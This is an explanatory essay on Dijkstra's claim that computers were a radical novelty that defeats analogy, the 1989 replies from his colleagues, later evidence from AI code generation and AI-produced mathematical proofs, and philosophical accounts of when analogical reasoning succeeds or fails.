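# When Analogies to Earlier Technologies Mislead

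## What did Dijkstra mean by a radical novelty?

An analogy is an inference that because two things are alike in some respects, what held for the first will hold for the second. People usually judge a new technology by asking what it resembles and expecting it to behave, sell or fail as the older thing did. The familiar technology is the source case, and the new one is the target case. In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1988) argued that this method works while change is gradual but fails at a sharp discontinuity, and that computers were such a discontinuity.

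Light bulbs show the ordinary form of the problem. For decades Americans bought bulbs by the watt, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy 101 Video* (2023). Watts measure the power a bulb draws, not the light it gives, but the rule worked for old-fashioned incandescent bulbs because those that drew more power also gave more light. LEDs need much less power for the same light. According to the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, a traditional 60-watt bulb gives about 800 lumens (the lumen is the unit of brightness), and an LED gives the same 800 lumens on about 9 watts. A shopper who followed the old rule and bought a 60-watt LED of that efficiency would get a bulb more than six times too bright.

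A technology can change in three ways that are easy to confuse. A jump is a single step on a measured trend that is worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. If lamps had been gaining one lumen per watt each year (an invented figure), the step from about 13 lumens per watt to about 89 would be a jump worth 76 years of progress. A change of rate is a lasting speeding up or slowing down of the trend, as if lamps had instead begun to gain five lumens per watt each year. A break in kind is a change in the causes or relations at work, so that rules learned from the source case no longer hold. The shopper is misled by a break in kind, because the rule about watts fails for the 800-lumen LED even though it is no brighter than the old bulb. A jump can also happen without a break in kind. If one new battery model brought ten years of improvement, its owner would still charge it exactly as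 before.

The mistake about the bulb was easy to correct, since the lumen already existed and makers could print it on the box. Other mistakes of this sort have had more serious consequences. In 2023 a New York lawyer named Schwartz had to explain why he had cited court cases that did not exist. The ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reports that he testified he had assumed ChatGPT was "like a super search engine". A search engine may return an irrelevant case, but it finds text that somebody wrote, whereas a chatbot composes text and can invent a citation to a judgment that no court ever gave. About three years later an Oregon attorney gave a similar explanation for a brief with at least 15 invented citations, and the presiding judge told him that it "couldn't just be a search engine", according to Law & Crime's *Court gives attorney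 record fine for error-filled brief 'fabricated' by AI*.

### The argument

Dijkstra dated his manuscript 2 December 1988, when he held a chair at the University of Texas at Austin. He had trained as a theoretical physicist and had won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, in 1972. He gave the talk the following February at a conference of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). It caused enough argument that *Teaching Computing Science* (Denning, 1989), in the association's magazine *Communications of the ACM*, printed it with critiques by seven colleagues and Dijkstra's reply.

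Dijkstra starts by observing that people plan for tomorrow "in yesterday's vocabulary", using concepts that got their meaning from past experience. Because the future differs from the past, the words never quite fit, so people stretch them a little with metaphors and analogies that link the novel to the familiar. Dijkstra does not object to this as long as change is slow enough. He does not say why slowness helps, but presumably each stretch then leaves only a small misfit, and people have time to correct the word from experience with the new thing before they stretch it again.

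Dijkstra calls something a radical novelty when it creates a discontinuity so sharp that people cannot understand it by gradually stretching familiar ideas. Past experience is then no longer relevant, he writes, analogies become too shallow, and metaphors become "more misleading than illuminating". The claim about metaphors is the strongest of these. People who know they don't understand something may investigate it, but a misleading metaphor leaves its user confident and wrong, as the New York lawyer was.

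Because Dijkstra thinks familiar concepts do harm, he says learners must drop them first and approach the novelty with a "blank mind", refusing to link it with what they already know. He compares this to learning a foreign language that can't be translated into one's mother tongue, and says that anyone who has learned quantum mechanics will know what he means. This comparison is itself an analogy, and Dijkstra had long used analogies himself. The historian Edgar Daylight notes that he repeatedly drew on physics to solve programming problems in the 1950s and 1960s. Mark Guzdial, who teaches computing and writes for Communications of the ACM, thinks that no learner could follow Dijkstra's advice.

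Because the work is hard, Dijkstra says, people prefer to deny that radical novelties exist. Gauss, for example, kept his non-Euclidean geometry to himself because he feared how it would be received. The mathematician Herbert Robbins ruled out any great leap in mathematical ability by comparing the brain to a sprinter. Schoolteachers disguise "plus" as "and", and let children count apples and pears but never percentages or electrons. Dijkstra also says that the Middle Ages combined rampant reasoning by analogy with almost total intellectual stagnation, and he takes the first to explain the second. This last example carries very little weight, because it asserts in one sentence a correlation across some thousand years of history. The rest of his case depends on what he can show about two properties of computers, scale and discreteness.

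### Scale

People cope with anything big by dividing it into parts and then dividing the parts. A town consists of neighbourhoods, a neighbourhood of streets, a street of buildings, a building of walls and floors, a wall of bricks, and so on down to the elementary particles. How many levels such a hierarchy needs depends on how far apart its largest and smallest sizes lie. In *The Humble Programmer*, his Turing Award lecture of 1972 and an earlier version of the same argument, Dijkstra supposes that the natural grain of space or time shrinks about tenfold with each step down. If R is the ratio of the largest size to the smallest and n the number of levels, then

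n ≈ log₁₀ R

so that a ratio of a thousand calls for about three levels and a ratio of a billion for about nine.

Dijkstra gets his ratio of a billion in two ways. He compares a microsecond with half an hour of computing, which is 1.8 billion microseconds, and a single bit with a few hundred megabytes (300 megabytes is 2.4 billion bits). The town, from its outskirts down to its particles, covers more than the nine levels in this ratio, but it has specialists all along the way, from the planner through the architect to the solid-state physicist, and none of them has to keep the whole range in mind. The programmer has to bridge the entire ratio with a single technology. Dijkstra holds that no earlier profession had faced this, and that the average mathematical theory is "almost flat" beside such a hierarchy.

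Dijkstra says that people who believe only in gradual change cannot see the difficulty. To them, a computer is just a somewhat bigger, faster and more flexible cash register. He thinks this comparison is far worse than comparing a supersonic jet with a crawling baby as means of transport, because the jet is only a thousand times as fast.

Dijkstra starts this part of his argument with a ratio of a billion, but the break in kind lies in the demand that ratio places on the mind. His argument would be just as strong if the ratio had grown to a billion gradually. He doesn't say how large the ratio must be before a machine is no longer just a bigger cash register. He also doesn't treat the figure as a measurement, since sixteen years earlier, in 1972, he had put the ratio at ten billion or more for the machines of that time.

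### Discreteness

Most devices that people grew up with behave continuously, which means that a small change in what one does brings a small change in what happens. Pressing a pencil slightly harder makes the line slightly thicker, and a violinist who misplaces a finger slightly plays slightly out of tune. Very often the behaviour is also monotonic, meaning that pushing harder never gives less. Together these properties let people judge a device by testing only the extremes, a shortcut that hardly anyone notices taking. Someone who wants to know whether a hammer suits a certain range of nails tries it on the smallest and the largest and, if both go in, trusts it with every nail in between.

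A program is a string of bits, and changing a single bit, the smallest possible change, can have the most drastic consequences. Flipping the leading bit of the eight-bit number 00000001 turns 1 into 129. Flipping a bit in an instruction may make the machine carry out a different instruction. Dijkstra writes that in the discrete world of computing, there is no meaningful measure by which small changes go with small effects, and there never will be; redundancy and error correction do not essentially change this. A program may therefore handle the smallest and largest inputs correctly and fail on one in the middle. This is why he insisted, in 1972 and again in 1988, that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

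Digital devices as such were not new. A typist who strikes a key gets a Q or a W and never a mixture of the two, and the cash register had discrete parts as well. Dijkstra's claim is that the computer was the first digital device on a large scale. (Some of the colleagues who answered him in 1989 doubted that either property was as new as he made out.)

The hammer is the essay's most precise example of how an analogy fails. Hammers and programs are alike in that people make both for a purpose and can try both out before relying on them. But the rule "test the ends and trust the middle" depends on a property that hammers have and programs lack. For most of his other examples, Dijkstra doesn't identify both the rule that fails and the reason it fails.

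### Borrowed words

Dijkstra argues that the two properties are radical largely by pointing to the language people in computing use. They speak of "software maintenance" as though programs wore out like cars, and he describes an oil company that believed its Pascal programs did not last as long as its Fortran programs because nobody maintained Pascal. Managers count the lines of code produced per month, as a factory counts its output, when Dijkstra thinks they should count them as "lines spent". The word "bug" suggests a creature that crept in while the programmer was looking elsewhere. Dijkstra prefers "error", which puts the blame on the programmer and also changes how people judge the program, since a program with one bug passes for almost correct when a program with one error is wrong. Calling a program "almost" correct makes sense only where small faults have small effects, so this complaint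 follows from his argument about discreteness.

Dijkstra is most critical of the habit of saying that programs want, know, expect or believe things, which he blames the mathematician John von Neumann for introducing. Elsewhere he called von Neumann's analogies between computers and brains worthy of "a medieval thinker", in a passage quoted in Mind Hacks' *Dijkstra on thinking machines* (2005). He suggests that university departments might fine undergraduates a quarter, graduate students two quarters and faculty members five dollars for talking this way. His first objection is that human beings are continuous systems, or think of themselves that way, and so make a poor model for discrete ones. His second is that people act in time, so anyone who pictures a program as a person pictures it running, and then tries to understand it by following one run after another.

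A puzzle shows why he thinks this is such a waste. Take a board of 8 by 8 squares and cut off two diagonally opposite corners, which leaves 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, cover the board? Checking every arrangement would take a very long time, but we can instead colour the squares as on a chessboard. Each domino covers one white square and one black, so 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. The two missing corners have the same colour, so the board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. This proves that the dominoes can't cover the board, without checking any arrangements. In the same way, Dijkstra wants programmers to prove things about a program's text instead of watching what happens when a machine executes it.

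Dijkstra planned a first-year programming course that would put the idea of a blank mind into practice. Students would learn to manipulate logical formulas with "true" and "false" renamed "black" and "white", so that they could not rely on intuition. They would write their programs in a language that no computer on campus could run, and prove each program correct. The course was meant to replace everyday analogies with formal logic.

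As proof that computers are radically new, the borrowed words do less than he needs. He reads them as frantic efforts to hide something frightening. Yet he began by saying that people always stretch old words over new things, and if they always do it, their doing it cannot tell a radical novelty from an ordinary one. Engineers rated motor cars in horsepower and came to no harm. What would tell the two apart is damage, meaning bad decisions that somebody can trace to the old word, and on damage Dijkstra has the story of the oil company and a guess. Denying the discreteness of computers, he supposes, costs the United States a million dollars a day. (By the time the talk reached print the guess had become millions, and the United States had dropped out of it.)

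### A discontinuity without a measure

Dijkstra does not say how to measure a discontinuity, or how sharp it must be before analogies fail. His examples from outside computing do not help with that, because he uses them as breaks in kind rather than points on a trend. They are relativity and quantum mechanics from science, and the atom bomb and the contraceptive pill from technology. Quantum mechanics removed the assumption that a particle has an exact position and an exact speed at the same time, which is different from scoring higher than the older physics on a shared scale. The atom bomb did multiply explosive power, and that could be counted as a jump on a trend, but Dijkstra does not mention it. He is struck by how inadequately statesmen, religious leaders and the public deal with the bomb and the pill.

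Forecasters who study trends also use the word "discontinuity", but they mean a sudden jump in a trend. Dijkstra meant that old concepts stop working. Either can happen without the other, so statistics on how often technologies jump are not enough on their own to settle whether he was right.

Without a measure, his argument also gives little help in deciding beforehand whether a break is coming. Dijkstra's own record shows this. In *The Humble Programmer* he warned that people who extrapolate smoothly from the recent past would think a revolution in programming next to impossible. He thought it a very real possibility that, well before the end of the 1970s, programmers would be able to build the kinds of systems that were then straining their abilities with a few percent of the labour and virtually no bugs. In 1988 he was still attacking the profession, which by his account had taken "How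 to program if you cannot" as its charter and went on refining its tests.

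## Was Dijkstra right about computers?

Most of the seven colleagues whose critiques Denning printed in December 1989 shared Dijkstra's wish for more rigour in teaching, but doubted that computers were new enough to make earlier experience useless. David Parnas, a software engineer, wrote that people who take part in an upheaval can rarely judge its importance, and that only time would show whether programming needed a radically new way of thinking or just the careful habits of good engineers. Thirty-seven years have now passed, long enough to test much of what both sides claimed.

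### Small changes and large effects

Parnas denied that only digital machines react violently to small changes. His example was resonance. A structure shakes hardest when something pushes it at its own natural frequency, so a slight change in the frequency of the push can make it collapse. Engineers describe a simple case with the formula

A = 1 / √((1 − r²)² + (2ζr)²)

where A is how many times further the structure moves than it would under a steady push of the same strength, r is the frequency of the push divided by the natural frequency, and ζ measures the damping. With light damping (ζ = 0.01), A is about 1.3 when r is a half and about 0.3 when r is 2, but it is 50 when r is 1. An engineer who tested only the two ends would approve a structure that fails in the middle. The rule that works for Dijkstra's hammer therefore fails for some old-fashioned machines too.

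The other part of Dijkstra's claim still holds in this example. The curve is steep but has no gaps, so an engineer who tests enough frequencies will see the curve rising toward the peak. Nobody can test a program this way. Two 32-bit numbers can form about 18 billion billion pairs, so a machine that tested a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years to confirm that a program adds them all correctly.

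Richard Hamming, known for his work on coding theory, had a better counterexample. He wrote that ordinary language is just as vulnerable to a single error. A contract that lacks one "not" may forbid what both parties wanted to permit, and people have lived with written language for thousands of years. But a human reader often notices the slip and supplies the missing word, while a computer carries out the text as written. If Hamming is right, discreteness was already familiar, and the new thing about computers was that they carry out discrete texts without any sense of what the writer meant.

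William Scherlis of Carnegie Mellon University granted that software is discontinuous in principle, but said that designers of large systems deliberately aim for "coarse continuity", so that a small investment brings a small improvement. His examples were the operating system Unix and the text editor GNU Emacs. On this view, "software maintenance" is a sensible name for adapting a system gradually as people's needs change. Hamming accused Dijkstra of wilfully misunderstanding the phrase. Phone users benefit from coarse continuity when an update leaves nearly everything where it was. But the continuity breaks down if the designers' work fails. In July 2024 a faulty update to one security program crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

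### Size and pace

Hamming also thought that enormous changes of scale were more common than Dijkstra supposed. His examples were the growth in signalling bandwidth and in the size and power consumption of particle accelerators. These examples miss Dijkstra's point because they concern growth over time, and a physicist with a huge accelerator does not have to think about the small one it replaced. Dijkstra was worried about the range that one programmer has to bridge at once, from a single bit to the whole store.

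Hamming's third example, the telephone network, is harder to dismiss. It was a single system of interconnected exchanges that predated the electronic computer, and he thought it was probably still more complex than any computer. Parnas added that engineers handle large problems by dividing them into parts, and that Dijkstra himself had led the way in showing programmers how to do this. Programmers have since largely worked this way, building on layers that other people wrote, and few ever need to think about the whole range from the bit upwards.

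Jacques Cohen, who worked on programming languages, objected that even political revolutions unfold fairly gradually, since gradual change is inherent in human societies. This may well be true of how people take up a new machine. But Dijkstra was claiming that computers were a break in kind. The pace of adoption doesn't settle whether people's old ideas fit the machine, because they can adopt it slowly and misunderstand it the whole time.

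### Analogy and experience

Richard Karp, who had won the Turing Award for his work on algorithms, attacked the idea that formal logic could replace analogy. He wrote that mathematicians discover truths by trial and error, with the help of pictures, examples and analogies. The proofs they then show each other are persuasive arguments. Nobody writes them out in full formal detail, because doing so is "hideously tedious" and no human reader could follow the result.

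Terry Winograd of Stanford, known for early work in artificial intelligence, pointed out that Dijkstra relied on his own "questionable analogies" to quantum physics and non-Euclidean geometry. Computers did differ from other devices in the ways Dijkstra described. Winograd agreed that it would be foolish to apply other engineers' methods unchanged, but he did not think the differences justified throwing away past experience.

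Dijkstra continued to use analogies while arguing against them. In *A few comments on "Computing as a Discipline"* (1989), he repeated that analogies between computing and older disciplines were too shallow to help. In the same note he urged programmers to get things right the first time, and supported this by contrasting Beethoven, who revised painfully, with Mozart and Schubert.

*Disputing Dijkstra, and Birthdays in Base 2* (Guzdial and Adams, 2020) argues that later research on learning favours Winograd. People learn by connecting new experience to old, and those who don't may memorise enough to pass a test without being able to use what they memorised. Students who study recursion, in which a procedure calls itself, talk about going "down" and coming "back up", although nothing in the computer moves in either direction. Guzdial, who wrote this half of the column, concedes that every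 such metaphor has limits. Dijkstra could reply that hundreds of first-year students had passed a course like his every year since the early 1980s, but this shows only that beginners can learn to manipulate formulas, not that they first set aside what they already knew.

### Dijkstra's rejoinder

Dijkstra answered all seven colleagues in a single page. He defended formal methods but did not discuss resonance, language or the telephone network.

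One of the objections he did answer came from Maarten van Emden, a specialist in programming languages. Van Emden liked the proposed course but thought that proving programs correct would remove only the minor part of the trouble with software. He wrote that the big problem is that people do not really know what they want and often find out only by running a program that does what they asked for. Dijkstra replied that a formal specification should act as a "logical firewall" between two problems. The "pleasantness problem" is whether people would like a machine that meets the specification, and it calls for psychology and experiment. The "correctness problem" is how to design such a machine, and it calls for symbol manipulation.

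Dijkstra said he had for years shared the doubt that mathematics could become much more formal, but had largely lost it. He expected that in about 50 years, or around 2039, the informality of the mathematics of his day would "definitely" be a thing of the past. In his experience, a well-chosen notation made proofs shorter than words did, the form of a theorem often strongly suggested how to prove it, and symbol manipulation was easier to teach than intuition. He thought logicians had mostly used logic for "soul-searching" when they should have treated it as an alternative to human reasoning. He asked anyone with a technical argument against the forecast to let him know, since it would save him a lot of work.

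### Testing and proof

Dijkstra's narrow claim about testing has held up. Tests can show that a program has no errors only if they cover every possible input, which Parnas agreed is hardly ever possible in practice. But Parnas argued that testing, unlike proof, can catch mistakes in the proofs themselves and reveal where a real machine departs from its mathematical model. Statistical tests can also estimate how likely a program is to fail.

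Later experience has counted against Dijkstra's broader verdict on software engineering. He called it "The Doomed Discipline" and compared people who refine their tests to alchemists. Winograd replied that a huge number of complex programs work without formal proof, and that engineers learn from each success and failure how to build more complex ones. Engineers have continued to do so, on a larger scale than either man had seen.

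Formal verification has also advanced, mostly where errors have very serious consequences. In 2009 the developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, completed a machine-checked proof that its C code meets its specification. The code had about 8,700 lines and the proof about 200,000, or some 23 lines of proof for each line of code. The work such proofs require helps explain why most programmers still rely on tests. Scherlis had recommended the less laborious approach of proving "small theorems about large systems".

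Volunteers used both approaches in November 2026 to check a computer-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Two of the programs they used come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dijkstra wanted everyone to write programs of this kind. The volunteers still ran several other checkers, written independently and in different programming languages. The proof-checkers thus had both testing and mathematical validation, which Parnas had said every engineering profession requires.

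### "Automatic programming"

Dijkstra called automatic programming a contradiction in terms. He used "computing" for symbol manipulation by machines and "programming" for symbol manipulation by people, so by his definitions a machine cannot program. He said computing science would always be concerned with the interplay between computing and programming.

Google and Anthropic now say that AI writes most of their new code. At Google, AI generated 25 percent of new code in October 2024, 50 percent by autumn 2025 and 75 percent by April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code it merged in May 2026. Both companies sell AI and are reporting on themselves. Nobody has measured the share across the industry, as *Google Says AI Generated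 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out. The closest figure comes from a survey of 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 percent of the code they contributed in 2025.

The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of work done because, as Dijkstra said, lines of code are lines spent. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has come to a similar view. According to Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA*, by October 2026 he thought the percentage had lost its relevance, and the company was tracking productivity and quality instead.

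Even if the true shares were half as large, they would refute Dijkstra's verdict as a prediction about what machines can do, and it would hold only as a definition. Human engineers still have a part. *75% of all new code at Google is AI-generated, Sundar Pichai says* (Singh, 2026) quotes Pichai describing the code as "AI-generated and approved by engineers". The engineers decide what they want and whether they have got it, which van Emden thought was the hardest part. But an engineer's approval doesn't prove that the code is correct, so the correctness problem remains about the same as it was when Dijkstra wrote.

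### The runner and the car

Dijkstra himself had objected to winning an argument by definition, in his comments on the mathematician Herbert Robbins. Robbins had said that nobody would ever run 100 metres in five seconds, however much people invested in training and machines, and that the same was true of the brain. It had not changed in five thousand years, he said, and mathematics already took it to the limit of its capacity. Dijkstra wrote in the margin, "so reduce the use of the brain and calculate!" He added that there could now be alternatives to running that were orders of magnitude more effective for getting quickly from A to B. A car can easily travel at 72 kilometres an hour, the speed needed to cover 100 metres in five seconds.

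Robbins and Dijkstra disagree about what in mathematics corresponds to the race. Robbins treats mathematics as something a brain does, while Dijkstra treats it as a destination that one may reach by any means. Robbins's rule about sprinting depends on the runner's own legs doing the moving. Similarly, human brains did the discovering in mathematics when he spoke, but nothing in his argument shows that this had to stay true.

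It has stopped being true on at least some problems. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level questions with known answers, which the research institute Epoch AI uses to test AI models. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5 percent of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 percent of a corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch had replaced or repaired faulty questions in between, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the corrections cannot account for a gap this large.

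Claims about open problems need more caution than claims about problems with known answers, because there is no answer key to check them against. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems, but it had only found existing papers, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports.

A year later, OpenAI released far more results, all produced by an unreleased model. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (6 October 2026) presented 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of problems. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so OpenAI was claiming some success on roughly one in eleven, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026). About 42 percent of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Within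 a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports. The batch as a whole has not been independently verified. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

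A Lean proof does not settle the matter either, because it establishes only the formal statement someone typed in. Leech and colleagues noted that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems. In September OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not correspond to the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but by a different argument. Scherlis warned in 1989 that the hard part of formal work is translating the world into symbols, and the Navier–Stokes case shows that this can be hard even when the starting point is already mathematics.

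The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has passed much stricter checks. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, several independent checkers had accepted the proof, and two tools had confirmed that the theorem was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Human experts had written that statement well before the proof existed (Loeffler and Stoll, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, 2025), so neither Alpöge nor Anthropic could have tilted it in their favour.

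Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", then corrected himself: "No, Claude flew". He unintentionally moved from Robbins's picture to Dijkstra's.

Dijkstra was right that something other than a better brain could transform mathematics, but he expected symbolic calculation to do it. Lean's checker fits that description, but Claude does not. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes modern AI models as "fuzzy and statistical", and they learn from enormous amounts of text that people wrote. They came out of artificial intelligence. Dijkstra called that field's efforts to mimic the human mind "rather silly" and thought it was popular because it made computers less frightening. His analogy gave him reason to think mathematics could be transformed, but he could not use it to predict what would transform it or when.

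Robbins can still make the serious objection that none of this is mathematics. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* values proofs for imparting understanding as well as certainty, and so far the new proofs have supplied mostly certainty. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. Robbins was wrong if mathematical ability means the power to settle mathematical questions, but his limit may be where he said it was if it means what a human mind can grasp.

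### The fifty-year forecast

Dijkstra's forecast for 2039 looks much less eccentric now than it did in 1989. Karp had called the prospects of proving programs correct automatically "rather bleak", though he was referring to the state of the art at the time. Karp's description of the work as tedious remained accurate for decades. When mathematicians were formalising the prime number theorem, software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend took on one piece at a time, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). But OpenAI says that its model took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and that formalising and verifying the solution took another 17.

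Dijkstra's forecast has held up better than one of his reasons for it, which was that formal proofs would be short. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) suggests that the de Bruijn factor, the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human version, is very large in theoretical computer science. A recent result in mathematical physics gives a rough idea of the scale. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory is mathematically sound takes up 1,147 pages in ordinary language and about a million lines in Lean. At 45 lines to the page, that is nearly 20 lines of code for each line of prose. Lean code differs, though, from the compact notation Dijkstra had in mind, which people would use to calculate by hand.

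Dijkstra also assumed that people would do the calculating. The five physicists who accepted the Yang–Mills proof at OpenAI's request checked that the Lean code addressed the right problem, but they wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the version in ordinary language. Mathematics may well become formal by 2039, but if it does, machines will probably write most of the formal proofs and other machines will read them.

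## How does an analogy carry knowledge, and how can it fail?

Dijkstra called analogies between computers and older things too shallow, and Winograd called Dijkstra's own analogies questionable, but neither offered a general test for whether an analogy is sound. Philosophers have looked for such a test since Aristotle. Paul Bartha writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) that nobody has yet found an acceptable rule for valid analogical inference. Still, the failed attempts have made it much clearer where the knowledge in an analogy comes from.

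In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued by analogy for life on other planets. Like the Earth, they orbit the sun, take their light from it and turn on an axis, and several have moons. He therefore thought it "not unreasonable" that living creatures might inhabit them.

In a 1966 book, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out arguments by analogy in two columns, one for the source case and one for the target case. She sorted the rows using terms that go back to the economist John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy consists of the known similarities and the negative analogy of the known differences. The neutral analogy is whatever we know about the source case but have not yet established for the target case.

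Anything new we learn from an analogy comes from its neutral part, the features we don't yet know to be shared, and so do the mistakes. When the New York lawyer Schwartz treated ChatGPT as a search engine, the positive analogy was that both answer a typed question with text in a few seconds. He did not know whether a real document lay behind each of ChatGPT's answers, so he assumed one did, as with a search engine. Anyone who knew how chatbots compose text would already have counted this as a difference, part of the negative analogy.

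### Counting likenesses

John Stuart Mill thought that an analogy gets stronger as the number of likenesses grows. If two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, he put the chance that the second shares any other property of the first at 0.9, provided that we know a lot about both. He dismissed Reid's argument because people knew so little about the planets.

The problem with Mill's method is that there is no fixed list of properties to compare. Someone comparing a car with a horse-drawn carriage can count the wheels as one similarity or as four. The list also depends on the purpose of the person making it, so an advocate of the comparison will find more similarities than a critic.

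Many likenesses have no bearing on the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that "has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that equal line segments do so too. If we counted every likeness as evidence, we would wrongly give this argument some support.

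### Relations before features

In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner gave a different account of what people carry over from one case to another. Her first example is that a battery is like a reservoir. People accept the comparison because both store potential energy and release it to power something else. It doesn't matter to them that both tend to be cylindrical or that reservoirs are bigger.

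Gentner distinguishes attributes, which describe a single object ("the sun is yellow"), from relations, which hold between two or more objects ("the planet revolves around the sun"). In her theory, people who interpret an analogy drop the attributes and try to keep the relations. They prefer relations that belong to a connected system, a preference she calls the systematicity principle.

She illustrates this with the old comparison between the atom and the solar system. The sun is both hotter and more massive than a planet, but only the relation between the masses carries over to the nucleus and the electron. Gravity pulls the sun and a planet together with a force

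F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Each body's acceleration is this force divided by its own mass, so the lighter body does nearly all the moving. Mass, distance, force and motion thus form a system in which a change to one affects the others, and temperature plays no part in it. The same system describes the nucleus and the electron if electric charges replace the masses in the formula for the force.

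Gentner points out that "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400" is just as good an analogy as "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4", even though 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200. The analogy depends only on the second number in each pair being twice the first.

Gentner was explaining how people understand an analogy, and she treated the truth of its conclusion as a separate question. The two have to be separated because a systematic analogy can still lead to a false conclusion. For example, the comparison between the atom and the solar system is still systematic, but physicists long ago gave up the idea that electrons follow orbits as planets do.

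Bartha objects that systematicity can even support the wrong conclusion. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is freezing today, like Antarctica, but it was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago. By Gentner's principle, the Antarctic comparison gives more support to life on Mars today, because the cold is an additional match. But cold makes life less likely, so ancient Mars was the more promising place for it.

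### The link to the conclusion

Hesse had required that the known likenesses be causally related, in the source case, to the feature one expects in the target case. She added that the analogy fails if an essential property or cause in the source case has been shown to be missing from the target case. In her example, an analogy with flowing fluid had helped scientists develop the theory of heat conduction. But the total quantity of a fluid stays the same as it moves, whereas rubbing one's hands together creates new heat. Hesse held that the discovery that heat is not conserved made the analogy unacceptable.

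Bartha thinks these conditions point in the right direction but rule out too much. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve similarities between lightning and the electricity he produced indoors, including the colour of the light, the crooked path and the smell of sulphur. Pointed metal attracted this electricity, so he guessed that it would also attract lightning. He knew of no causal link between the twelve similarities and the attraction to points, but the guess was a good one, and he sensibly asked for an experiment to test it.

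Bartha replaces Hesse's conditions with two broader ones. First, the source case must show a clear connection between the known similarities and the feature one wants to project onto the target. This connection may be a cause, a statistical correlation or a mathematical proof. Second, there must be some reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target case, and no known difference that would break it.

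Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. He applies this idea to the question of whether the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with the same surface area. A rectangle and a box differ in many ways, but we only need to look at what a proof about rectangles uses. If the sides are a and b, a fixed perimeter means that a + b is fixed, and the area is a · b. One proof uses the fact that two positive numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal.

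The same idea works for the box. If its sides are a, b and c, three of its faces have the areas ab, bc and ca, and a fixed surface area means that the sum of these three numbers is fixed. Their product is

ab · bc · ca = (abc)²

which is the square of the volume. Three positive numbers with a fixed sum also have their largest product when they are equal, and ab, bc and ca are equal only when a = b = c. So the cube does have the largest volume. The extra dimension looked like an important difference, but it didn't affect the step on which the proof depends.

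People can seldom check an analogy so neatly with new technologies or new drugs, because they don't know all the relevant factors. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing a compound, now known as meperidine, for its effect on spasms. He saw that it made the tails of mice curve into an S, which researchers had observed only with morphine. He conjectured that the compound might also relieve pain, as morphine does, and tests on animals and then on people showed that it did. The analogy gave him a good reason to run the tests, but it could not have replaced them.

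### Facts about the case

The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general rule, however elaborate, can separate good analogies from bad ones. He thinks an analogical inference is always justified by some particular fact about the things compared, which he calls the "fact of analogy", and that people have to establish this fact by investigation.

Galileo's argument for mountains on the moon fits this view well. Through his telescope he saw points of light in the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight. On Earth, the sun similarly lights the mountaintops at dawn before it reaches the valleys. Galileo concluded that the moon had mountains, and he made a reasonable estimate of their height. His inference depended only on light and shadow working the same way in both places, so the many other differences between the moon and the Earth didn't matter.

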